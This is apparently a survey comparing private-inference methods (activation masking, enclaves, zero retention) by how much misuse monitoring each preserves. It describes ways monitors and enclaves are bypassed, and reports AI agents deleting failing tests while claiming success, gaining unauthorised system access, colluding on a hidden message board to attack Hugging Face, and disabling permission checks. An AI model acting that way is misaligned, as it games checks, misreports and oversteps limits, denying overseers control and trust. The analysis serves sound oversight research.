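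Noise weak enough to keep answers good may also leave the text readable. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Cape, another scheme based on differential privacy, in which the user perturbs the prompt. An attacker still recovered about 85% of the tokens, compared with over 97% without protection. The attack in *Hidden No More* also still worked against various noise-based defences. A retrained probe would probably work at these noise levels too.

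### Talaria's removable masks

In Talaria, Huang and colleagues hide activations with noise that can be subtracted exactly, so the answer is unchanged. The provider keeps the weights on ordinary GPUs, and an enclave that the client has verified holds the prompt, the answer and the masks. Before each multiplication by the weights, the enclave adds a large random mask M to the activation x. The GPU computes (x + M)W = xW + MW, and the enclave subtracts MW to get xW.

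The enclave does not have the weights W, so it can't compute MW directly. It sends the GPU a fixed set of public base lists once, and the GPU multiplies each one by W and returns the results. For every token, the enclave makes a mask M by mixing the base lists in fresh, secret proportions. It then mixes the returned results in the same proportions to get MW.

Talaria gave the same answers as the original model in all of the paper's tests. Token recovery fell from 97.6% to 1.3% for prompts and from 97.5% to 1.3% for answers. With many clients, Talaria also responded faster than a system that ran a full copy of the model in an enclave for each client.

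These masks cannot hide any direction perpendicular to all the base lists. For example, if activations have three numbers and the base lists are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the direction (1, 1, −1) is perpendicular to both. Adding 50 times the first list to −70 times the second gives the mask (50, −70, −20), which turns x = (2, −1, 3) into (52, −71, −17). A probe with weights (1, 1, −1) gives the masked activation a score of 52 − 71 + 17 = −2, the same as the original's score of 2 − 1 − 3 = −2.

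Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They must use fewer base lists than there are numbers in an activation, because a full set would let the client side work out the provider's weights. With 4,000 base lists and 4,096 numbers, the GPU would receive 96 exact values for each token. Thomas and colleagues argue that even one number may be enough to identify a token, so a provider could probably identify many tokens from these values by testing candidates. A probe might gain much less from them. If the signal for harm is spread evenly over all directions, restricting the probe to those 96 would shrink a gap of 3 standard deviations to 0.46, and the probe would catch about 3% of harmful requests.

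Designers often limit masks in this way to save time. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that computing the effect of a new mask inside an enclave is slow, so systems combine masks from a small precomputed set. They exploited this shortcut to recover one layer's secrets from Llama-3-8B in about six minutes. However, the systems they attacked protect a provider's weights from users, rather than users' prompts from the provider.

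A provider using Talaria can't usefully run its ordinary probes on the masked activations. The enclave has the unmasked activations, so a monitor could run there if the client accepted it.

### Weaker privacy than encryption

| Scheme | Who runs the weights | Who holds the secret | Provider's or host's existing probe | Text recovered in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConjFormer | Host | User | Fails | At most 1.3% of tokens within ten guesses |
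| Equivariant Encryption | Untrusted machines | User | Fails | No results reported |
| STIP | Host | Developer and user | Fails unless the developer reorders it | Nearly all prompts, for this type of reordering |
| Cape | Provider | User | Depends on the noise | About 85% of tokens |
| Talaria | Provider, with an enclave | Enclave | Fails outside the enclave | About 1% of tokens |

The reordering schemes have the worst tradeoff between privacy and monitoring. They immediately prevent an honest provider from using a probe that takes little compute, but a curious provider can still read a short prompt in a couple of minutes. ConjFormer and Equivariant Encryption also disable existing probes, and neither offers the kind of security proof that encryption does. Talaria has better test results, but its privacy depends on the enclave and on how much the masks leave uncovered.

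Stronger disguises would not solve the monitoring problem on their own. A probe works by telling two kinds of activation apart, so a disguise that prevented every attacker from telling any two prompts apart would also stop the probe. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can tell activations apart under ideal masks, which cover every direction. If two activations differ by a total of 10 and each number in the mask comes from a range of a million, an attacker or a probe can correctly guess which activation is behind the mask at most 50.0005% of the time, even with unlimited computing power.

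Rotations have one practical advantage over encryption for an overseer. Once a key holder supplies Qw for a fixed rotation, the provider can read the corresponding score on every later request with no more computation than an ordinary probe, whereas homomorphic encryption requires someone to decrypt each verdict before the provider can read it.

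## Running the model in sealed hardware

Talaria puts the prompt, the answer and the masks in an enclave and leaves the model outside. A simpler plan is to put the whole model inside. The model then computes on unmasked numbers in memory that the machine's operator cannot read. A monitor in the enclave can use all these numbers, while a monitor anywhere else gets only ciphertext.

### One request, step by step

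Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a general design for such a service. Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a prototype at Stanford in 2025, which they describe in *Mind the Trust Gap*. Suppose the customer who wants a port scanner uses a service like this.

When the provider starts the enclave, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software it loads. The hardware updates this fingerprint with each piece of software. In a toy version, it multiplies the current fingerprint by 31, adds the next piece's number, and keeps the last three digits. If the firmware is 214, the operating system 587, the model server 902 and a probe 45, the fingerprint goes from 214 to 221, then 753, then 388. Changing the probe's number to 46 would make the final fingerprint 389. Real measurements use cryptographic hash functions, which make it impractical to find different software with the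 same fingerprint.

The customer's software now requests an attestation and includes a random number in the request. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and a public key made inside the enclave. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the published one. If any check fails, it sends no prompt.

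The random number shows that the statement is new. An early version of WhatsApp's AI system left out this number, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Anyone who broke into an enclave once could have copied its statement and keys, then used them indefinitely to pass off a fake server as a real one. Meta fixed this before launch.

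Next, the two sides agree on a secret key over a network that the provider can watch. In a common method, both start from public numbers, say 5 and 23. The customer's machine picks a secret 3 and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The enclave picks a secret 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17. The customer's machine then computes 17³ and the enclave computes 10⁷. Divided by 23, both leave a remainder of 14, which is the shared key. An eavesdropper sees only the public numbers and the 10 and 17. With numbers hundreds of digits long, working out the secrets from these would take far too much computing. The signed statement must include the enclave's number, because otherwise the operator could replace it with a number of its own.

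The customer's machine encrypts the question with this key. Software in the enclave decrypts it, splits it into tokens and passes them to the GPU. In the Stanford prototype, the main processor and the GPU are both sealed, and they encrypt everything they send each other. The model runs as usual, and the enclave encrypts the finished script before sending it back.

Deletion depends mostly on the software. The hardware does not erase a conversation when it ends, so the customer needs to know that the attested code discards it. When the environment shuts down, the hardware destroys the memory keys, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains, so any remaining ciphertext becomes unreadable. The prototype also makes a new key for every session, so someone who later steals a long-term key can't decrypt old traffic.

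### Speed

Biderman and colleagues found that a sealed GPU calculates as fast as an ordinary one. The delay comes from encrypting the data that passes between the GPU and the main processor, and it matters less for a large model, which does more calculation per transfer. For short prompts and answers, sealing reduced the number of requests handled per second by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.3% for one with 32 billion. With the larger model and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, sealing added just under 1% to the response time. Checking the attestation added another 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. Homomorphic encryption, by comparison, makes a model thousands of times slower.

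These figures may make the method look better than it is. The overhead rose significantly when the GPU handled 32 or more requests at once. Biderman and colleagues consider that many unusual for chat, but a busy provider might run that many to save money. They used one GPU, while the largest models need many. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of the links between GPUs. The prototype ran on Microsoft's cloud with closed-source software underneath, so its users still had to trust Microsoft.

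### A monitor inside the enclave

An enclave controls who can reach the memory and, unlike encryption and disguises, doesn't change the numbers that the server receives. A probe in the enclave therefore reads the same activations and gives the same scores as it would in an ordinary service. The old thresholds still work, and comparing a score with a threshold takes one instruction instead of a chain of polynomials. A text monitor can also run in the enclave if there is room for a second model.

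Engineers have to build the monitor into the enclave's software, because the hardware switches off the breakpoints, traces and counters that an outside program could use to observe the model. The other parties also have to accept the monitor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the enclave's program may use the weights and inputs only in ways that inference absolutely requires. Read literally, that rule excludes a misuse monitor.

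Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, proposes instead that every input be required to pass through safety classifiers. The enclave would send flagged conversations to a second sealed system, which would decide how to handle them under its own privacy rules. An auditor could confirm that the classifiers were there by requesting an attestation and reviewing the code, without reading anyone's messages.

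A monitor in an enclave can block an answer without notifying anyone outside. If the provider also wants to suspend the account, the code has to send a verdict out of the enclave. Sending one is easier here than in Min and colleagues' encrypted system, where only the user could decrypt the monitor's decision. If the source code is public, customers can see what a verdict contains, such as an account number, a category and a severity.

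| Task for the provider | Ordinary service | Enclave with no monitor | Enclave with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score activations | Yes | No | Yes, inside |
| Block a harmful answer | Yes | No | Yes, inside |
| Learn which account set off an alert | Yes | No | If the code sends it out |
| Read the conversation behind an alert | Yes | No | Only if the code or the customer releases it |
| Search last month's conversations | If it kept them | No | Only if the code kept them and allows searches |
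| Change the monitor without telling customers | Yes | No monitor to change | Not if the measurement covers it |

The provider's staff lose the most. If an alert reaches them as only a category and an account number, they can't open the conversation to check it. They also can't study the attacks that the probe missed, because those produce no alert. When researchers discover a new kind of attack, nobody can search earlier conversations for it unless the code kept them and allows such a search.

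Deception raises the same difficulty. Suppose a probe flags the agent that deleted failing tests and reported success. The enclave could warn the customer, who can look at the files. The developer would learn that its agents had set off, say, forty deception alerts that week, but would not know whether the agents had lied, made mistakes or written fiction. It would need customers to share some of the conversations before it could correct the model.

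Attestation also gives the provider some control that encryption does not. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the model's weights stay encrypted until an enclave sends its attestation to a key service, which releases the key only if the measurement is correct. A provider could configure the service to withhold the key from any enclave that lacks the agreed monitor. This would be most useful where the customer owns the machines, because the customer could not remove the monitor without losing access to the model. NVIDIA has a reference design for this arrangement, in which the model's provider sees no inputs or outputs.

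However, an attestation covers only one environment, and Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second one on the same machine without a monitor. A provider that wants to catch misuse has no reason to do this. The possibility matters more to a regulator that wants to know whether the provider monitors all of its own work.

### Updating a monitor that customers have checked

Suppose a new jailbreak starts circulating and the probe misses it. The provider retrains the probe on examples from its own laboratory. In an ordinary service, the provider could copy the probe's new weights to its servers the same afternoon.

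In an enclave, the change alters the measurement, just as replacing probe 45 with probe 46 changed 388 to 389. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, any change to the software image, the model or the configuration does this. Cohere's build process registers the new measurements with an attestation service, and customers' software connects only to enclaves with registered measurements.

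The delay depends on who has to approve the change. If the customer's software accepts whatever measurement the provider registers, the new probe could be running within hours. The customer would then have a record of the change but no chance to object beforehand. If the customer's engineers insist on reading the new code first, the provider has to wait for them. A provider with a thousand customers may have to wait for the slowest reviewer or run several versions at once.

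Such reviews take a lot of work. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one volunteer reviewer, a company called teemoon, examined dozens of software images that the provider NEAR AI released between July and November 2026.

The provider also has to retire the old version, because an enclave with last month's probe still has a valid attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone restarts a decommissioned enclave with a known security flaw and uses it to get the key to the model's weights. A customer who wanted weaker monitoring could try the same thing with an enclave that has an outdated probe. The key service therefore has to stop releasing keys to old versions, although customers who are still reviewing the new version would lose service.

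A faster method is to treat the probe as data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that can load many models, with the weights encrypted and kept separate from the program. A linear probe is only 4,096 numbers and a constant, so it could be loaded the same way without changing the measured code. This would also keep the probe secret, whereas the program is usually open to inspection. An attacker who had both the probe and an open-weight model could practise against them offline.

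The customer would then not know when the probe changed or what it was meant to detect. Including a fingerprint of the probe's weights in the attestation would reveal that they had changed, but not why. Jointly signed monitoring plans are meant to supply the reason. If the measured code lets only one category and one severity per request leave the enclave, a probe with a new purpose still can't send out whole conversations.

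Loading new data into a running enclave creates a security risk. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system read some configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used one of these files to make the enclave load malicious code that copied out every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct. Meta now restricts what the files can contain. A probe file should be safer if the program accepts only a fixed quantity of numbers, but someone has to verify that the program enforces this limit.

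The provider's one quick remedy that needs nobody's approval is to shut the service down. According to Cohere, the operator of the machines still controls scheduling and can stop the environment at any time. If a dangerous jailbreak is spreading, the provider can keep the service off until the new probe is ready, but every honest customer also loses access.

### Services in use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's phone, and Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for its own devices. Gloria Z writes that these two designs, WhatsApp's, and one from a firm called Tinfoil follow a consistent pattern. The user's software checks an attestation and opens an encrypted channel to the enclave. For the check to mean anything, the company also has to publish logs of its software releases or give outsiders a way to audit the code.

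Sealed hardware can run a model without a misuse monitor. Apple or Google could include one, but an attestation only confirms which software is running, so outsiders would have to examine the published software to find out. The need for a monitor also varies with the task. A system that summarises a family's messages gives an intruder little help, whereas a general chatbot can write a port scanner. Meta built WhatsApp's enclaves for features such as message summaries, but WhatsApp's newer Incognito Chat, described in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), is a text-only chatbot that uses the same kind of hardware.

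Cohere sells sealed inference to businesses through an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the encrypted version launched on 16 September 2026. Cohere says it can still see which model a request is for, how busy the machines are, and the timing and volume of the traffic. It does not list alerts from a misuse monitor. It also says that no support or debugging route bypasses the enclave, and that it would have no readable prompts to hand over if a court demanded them.

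Oversight of a Model Vault therefore falls mainly to the customer. A bank could log its employees' prompts before they leave its network, and its security team could investigate an employee who asked for malware. That arrangement fails if the customer itself is misusing the model. Cohere could vet customers before signing contracts, but after that it would see little more than their traffic volumes.

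Kerner found it unclear whether customers verify the environment once, when it starts, or on every request. Cohere says that the customer's software checks the environment before sending data and that every response carries a certificate. But a certificate based on a measurement taken at start-up describes the software as it was then, so it may not show whether an intruder has taken over the program since.

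OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that on 25 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial with a small group of customers, using sealed hardware with attestation. How much oversight OpenAI keeps depends on whether its activation classifiers also run inside the sealed hardware, and on what they can report. The company's existing scheme for alerts without content, which OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* calls Private Safety Processing, covers stored data.

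### Failures in November 2026

The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. Somebody did, which revealed a breach or misuse. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers. Miller says these were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala sells only enclave-based inference. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but sent none after 11 November.

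Phala's breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker also got in through the company's monitoring dashboard, which the enclave did not protect. An outside developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic. The enclave hardware had not failed, and Miller thinks the enclave should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

At NEAR AI, the flaw was inside the enclave. The company runs its models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a route for loading new weights while it is running. Data sent to that route can run as code, so the route is supposed to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A bug in the company's own proxy, the program that receives outside requests, let an attacker reach one of the administrator routes, and the attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November.

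Updating a monitor as data is risky because a route that lets a provider replace a probe within minutes can let an intruder do the same. An intruder who can run code in the enclave could switch the monitor off and read every prompt. The provider's staff might not notice, since the isolation that hides prompts from them could also hide the intruder.

The NEAR AI attack also shows that a code review may give little protection. The reviewers at teemoon noticed the missing password in August, and in September they noted that only the proxy blocked outside access to the administrator routes. But they missed both steps that the attacker combined. Attestation would not have helped, because NEAR AI was running exactly the software it had published.

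Venice, a reseller, had a weakness in its key handling. The user's software sends a key with each request, which the enclave uses to encrypt the answer. Venice's format puts this key in the unencrypted part of the message, which Venice's server rewrites every time. An employee or intruder could therefore substitute another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported the flaw after four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed it. Miller does not report that anyone exploited it.

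These are small companies, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software they share. But large companies make similar mistakes. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system before launch, eight of them serious. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and did not fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can protect private AI features, but only if developers get hundreds of details right. It expects other companies to repeat many of the same errors.

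### Physical attacks

Good software does not protect an enclave from someone who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on the main enclave technologies from Intel and AMD. In one approach, the attacker inserts a device between the processor and its memory to record the data passing between them. The data is encrypted, but patterns in the ciphertext can help the attacker recover keys.

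A hospital that rents sealed machines may decide that the cloud company's locked cages and cameras are enough protection. A customer who wants to keep data from the cloud company itself faces a greater risk, because that company controls the cages and cameras. Cohere lists attacks requiring deep physical access among the risks its service does not eliminate.

A stolen signing key would be worse than a stolen conversation. Gloria Z notes that anyone who holds such a key can, in principle, sign an attestation for any software without running it on a real enclave. A dishonest operator could then use false attestations to convince customers that their privacy was protected, or a regulator that a monitor was running.

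### Objections to enclaves and the case for them

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, doubts that enclaves make AI features safe for private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write for the group that end-to-end encryption helps give users a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company can't read their messages. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on the user's device than about those that run on a company's server, even inside an enclave. EFF also wants system-level AI on devices to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

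A related post, *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, more bluntly calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and recommends running the AI on the user's own machine.

The objection is strong when a user who currently sends end-to-end encrypted messages adds an AI feature that runs in an enclave. The encryption depends on mathematics that anyone can study, but with the enclave the user must also trust the chip makers, firmware that is partly secret, and software that may contain a bug like NEAR AI's.

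The provider of an ordinary chatbot can already read everything its users send. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains why enclaves are attractive for keeping such data private. End-to-end encryption is enough for storing files, but a server that has to search or analyse data needs to read it, unless it uses computationally demanding techniques such as homomorphic encryption. With enclaves, one company runs the chip and another secures it, which makes it much harder for a provider acting alone to read prompts.

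Leaving things as they are also has a downside. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues that someone who doesn't feel safe asking an AI assistant about a worrying symptom may not ask. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the views of Moxie Marlinspike, a creator of the messaging app Signal. He opposes AI companies' surveillance of their users and runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read.

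Gloria Z and Tetali both reject the assumption that monitoring requires this kind of surveillance, and enclaves partly support their argument. An enclave is the only technique for hiding prompts from a provider that runs a large model at close to full speed and leaves an existing probe as accurate as before. EFF is less worried about running the AI on the user's own device, which is better for privacy but much worse for oversight. A model that can plan a break-in needs that oversight, though a small model that summarises messages may not need much.

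## What is gained and lost by keeping records of use

Zero data retention lets the provider read a request while the model processes it but not afterwards, whereas encryption, disguised activations and enclaves prevent the provider from reading it even during processing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells many companies' models through Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* defines the strictest setting as one in which AWS writes no request or response data to durable storage and shares none with the model's developer.

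In the port scan example, the provider's monitors work as usual and can still block the script, but the server discards everything after it answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that live classifiers still check all traffic from customers with zero retention.

The privacy is weaker than what encryption provides. The customer has only a promise about what the provider's software does after reading the prompt. An intruder on a running server can also copy prompts as they arrive, which may be how thieves got the secrets that HD Moore planted with inference hosts.

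### What a provider cannot do without records

A monitor that keeps no records has to judge each request separately, so it can't connect a question about mail servers on Tuesday with one about surviving a restart on Thursday.

Linking requests can turn a poor monitor into a useful one. Suppose a monitor flags 20% of an attacker's requests and 2% of an honest user's. Nobody would suspend an account over one such flag. But if the provider counts flags over 30 requests and investigates any account with four or more, it will catch 88% of attackers and only 0.3% of honest users. (This assumes that one flag doesn't make the next more likely. That is too generous, since an honest security engineer may set off alerts all day.)

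To do that, the provider needs only a tally of flags for each account, which it could keep while deleting the text. The tally fails if the attacker spreads the 30 requests over ten accounts, because no account then makes enough requests to reach four flags. To notice that the ten accounts belong together, the provider has to compare the text of their requests.

A provider that deletes the text also can't search old traffic for a new kind of attack, just as it couldn't with an enclave that keeps nothing, and it can't investigate incidents either. For example, if a company's network goes down the night after somebody asked for a port scanner, the provider can't check whether its model wrote the tool responsible.

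Without records, honest customers also lose evidence that could support their explanations. Suppose the provider suspends the customer over the port scan, and the customer replies that it owns the network. The provider has an alert but not the conversation that triggered it. The customer may have kept a copy, but the provider can't easily tell whether it has been edited. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails customers for information when it detects possible abuse and may suspend those who don't answer. Without a record, AWS would have little to check their answers against.

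### The arithmetic of rare events

Appeals matter because most flags are wrong. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 90 requests and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tried on live traffic flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, 10 million requests would still produce 5,000 flags.

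A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it examines each flagged request more carefully and again catches 90% of the harmful ones, but now wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both monitors | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

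These numbers are better than a provider should expect, because two monitors often make the same mistakes. Even with these numbers, a provider that suspended every account behind the 181 remaining flags would be acting on more harmless requests than harmful ones.

A human reviewer has to tell them apart. At ten minutes each, checking 181 flags would take about 30 hours, while checking all 10,090 would take almost 1,700. The reviewer also needs context that a single request doesn't contain, such as whether the customer scans the same network every week. Under zero retention, both monitors can run before the server deletes the text, but a reviewer can't read it an hour later.

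Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models this way. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary of a company document, describes an automated second stage that filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 sessions a week for researchers to read.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards. That day, Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and answers for these "Mythos-class" models, and for any later models of similar ability, on every platform that offers them. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had arranged zero retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI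 Security, Data Retention* points out that it overrode their existing agreements and allowed no opt-out.

Anthropic's main reason was the need to link requests over time. It named best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company also wanted to reduce false positives in its filters. To find out why a monitor wrongly flagged 10,000 requests, an engineer has to be able to read some of them.

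By default, no Anthropic employee can open a stored conversation. If an automated system flags one, an approved reviewer can open it, and the company records each access in a log that reviewers cannot change. Eligible organisations can manage the encryption keys themselves and receive records of who opened their conversations. Anthropic also told customers it would use the data only for safety and would not train new models on it.

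Anthropic automatically deletes records after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. It can hold flagged conversations for up to two years, according to *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (Babu, 2026). In the example above, the provider could keep the 90 harmful conversations for that long, along with about 10,000 harmless ones unless reviewers cleared them sooner.

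A provider could instead keep only the traffic its monitor flags. AWS does this for most of the OpenAI models on Bedrock, storing flagged traffic for up to 30 days, but it stores all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1. The comparison below shows what each policy would keep from the same 10 million requests.

| Policy | Harmful requests kept | Harmless requests kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | 0 | 0 |
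| Keep flagged requests | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Keeping every request adds ten harmful ones to the record, along with nearly 10 million harmless ones. Those ten matter because the monitor missed them, and the provider can't learn to catch them if it never sees them. The full record also contains the ordinary-looking requests around each flagged one, which a reviewer needs for context and which may be part of an attack.

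Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise. If an attacker worked slowly over three months, only a third of the evidence would be in storage at any time.

### What stored records have revealed

The most direct evidence for the rule comes from cases where a thief steals a company's account or key and uses it to attack that same company. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen such attacks in production and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. "Several" is vague, and the claim comes from a company defending an unpopular rule.

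*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier case that fits Anthropic's description of attacks carried out in pieces. Anthropic attributed the operation, which targeted about thirty organisations, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent on its own. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them, which would have been very hard without stored conversations.

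Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. They include cyberattacks, state surveillance, influence campaigns, weapons work and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The case studies involve Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which the June rule doesn't cover. Anthropic presumably found these cases with the records it was already keeping. It is hard to know whether customers with zero retention misuse models as often, because nobody has the records needed to compare them.

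Records have also exposed misconduct by models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and reported three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models and dates the review covered and whether these were the only incidents. Anthropic can answer these questions only for runs that left a record.

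In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. A monitor that scored each agent separately and kept no text might have caught individual steps, but an investigator could hardly have worked out from its scores which agents had cooperated with each other, or why.

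Anthropic had an incident with no record to examine. An employee whose AI use was outside the company's logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but according to ai.rud.is, the company can't confirm this. The missing record matters even though the deletion itself is known, because a mistake and a deliberate act call for different remedies.

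The clearest example of re-examining old traffic followed a fault at Anthropic. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors who rate Claude's answers had about 133 million exchanges with it without the filters that block biological misuse. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the stored transcripts. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

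If Anthropic had kept these transcripts for only 30 days, it could have checked about 12 million exchanges, assuming they were spread evenly over the eleven months. Under the June rule, it could therefore have checked only a small part of this failure, and with zero retention, none of it.

Stored records don't help if nobody reviews them, however. One of Anthropic's internal monitors checks only 0.2% of requests in some traffic. All the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its rating for misalignment risk happened in that traffic.

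### What records cost the people in them

The same stored conversations attract thieves. An intruder who has access to a service with zero retention for one day can read that day's requests. With 30-day retention, the intruder can take 31 days' worth, plus up to two years of flagged conversations, which are likely to be sensitive even when they are harmless. Encryption keys held by the customer reduce this risk, but the monitoring software still has to read the data.

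Insiders are harder to keep out because they need access to do their jobs. In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including one it had not released to the public. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip after the route had been open for weeks, and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors reached no customer data. A tamper-proof log makes it much easier to prove that a reviewer looked at something they shouldn't have, but someone still has to read the log, and by then the reviewer has seen the conversation.

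Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until late September. The order exempted customers using its API with zero retention, so zero retention protected them in a way that a deletion schedule could not.

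Governments ask for data as well. Anthropic acknowledges that the law enforcement requests it processes may include the content of conversations. The CLOUD Act is a further problem for European customers, because it lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), raised this problem within days of the June rule.

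Lawyers, doctors and bankers have obligations to people who never agreed to have their information kept or reviewed. If a law firm asks a model to summarise a client's confession, a false alarm could put the confession in front of a reviewer at a technology company. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned people in those professions to consider the retention policy before giving Fable a sensitive document. Customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that the reviewers needed to be the customers' own employees, who were already trained and cleared to see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

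Surveillance is the hardest harm to limit. A provider that switches its monitor from detecting bomb-making to detecting political opinions can also apply it to past conversations if it has kept records. Anthropic promises not to do this, but a later management or a government with a court order might want to, and users can't take back what they have already typed.

Retention can reduce oversight if it drives customers away. Teams that reject the retention rule can stay on Claude Opus 4.8, which AWS lists among the models whose data it never retains. They can also switch to a model that no provider monitors. According to ai.rud.is, the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. Attackers have the strongest reason to switch, but when honest companies do too, they lose monitoring that might have caught a thief using their credentials or an agent misbehaving on their systems.

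### Duties to keep and duties to delete

The law gives reasons both for and against keeping records of use. Under US federal law, an online service that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearing house and preserve the reported material for a year, though it doesn't have to search for such material. Anthropic made 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026 after matching uploads against fingerprints of known material, and another 2,018 after a classifier detected new material. Bedrock reserves the right to store and review images that its detector flags. The EU's AI Act requires logs of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to be kept for at least six months.

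The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and gives people a qualified right to have it erased. It sets no specific time limit, so a provider that keeps data for 30 days has to be able to explain why 10 would not be enough. American health organisations can share patients' records with a contractor only under a special agreement. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, so could not lawfully send health data to Fable under the June rule.

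### The reaction to the June rule

Bedrock's customers had a particular grievance because, with every earlier model on the service, their prompts had stayed inside AWS. Under Fable's launch terms, prompts and answers went to Anthropic, whose staff might review flagged content. Farris argued that this removed the whole reason for buying a model through Bedrock, and one German user called the rule a deal breaker. Regulated companies faced contract amendments, new entries on their lists of data processors and a new legal review of each use. AWS switched the option on at launch without warning security teams, and it described the setting that would block it in a little-noticed part of its documentation.

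Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within about a day, while its lawyers studied the terms. The company's concern was partly commercial, because investigating a flagged conversation could expose Microsoft's information to a rival (Windows Central, *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*).

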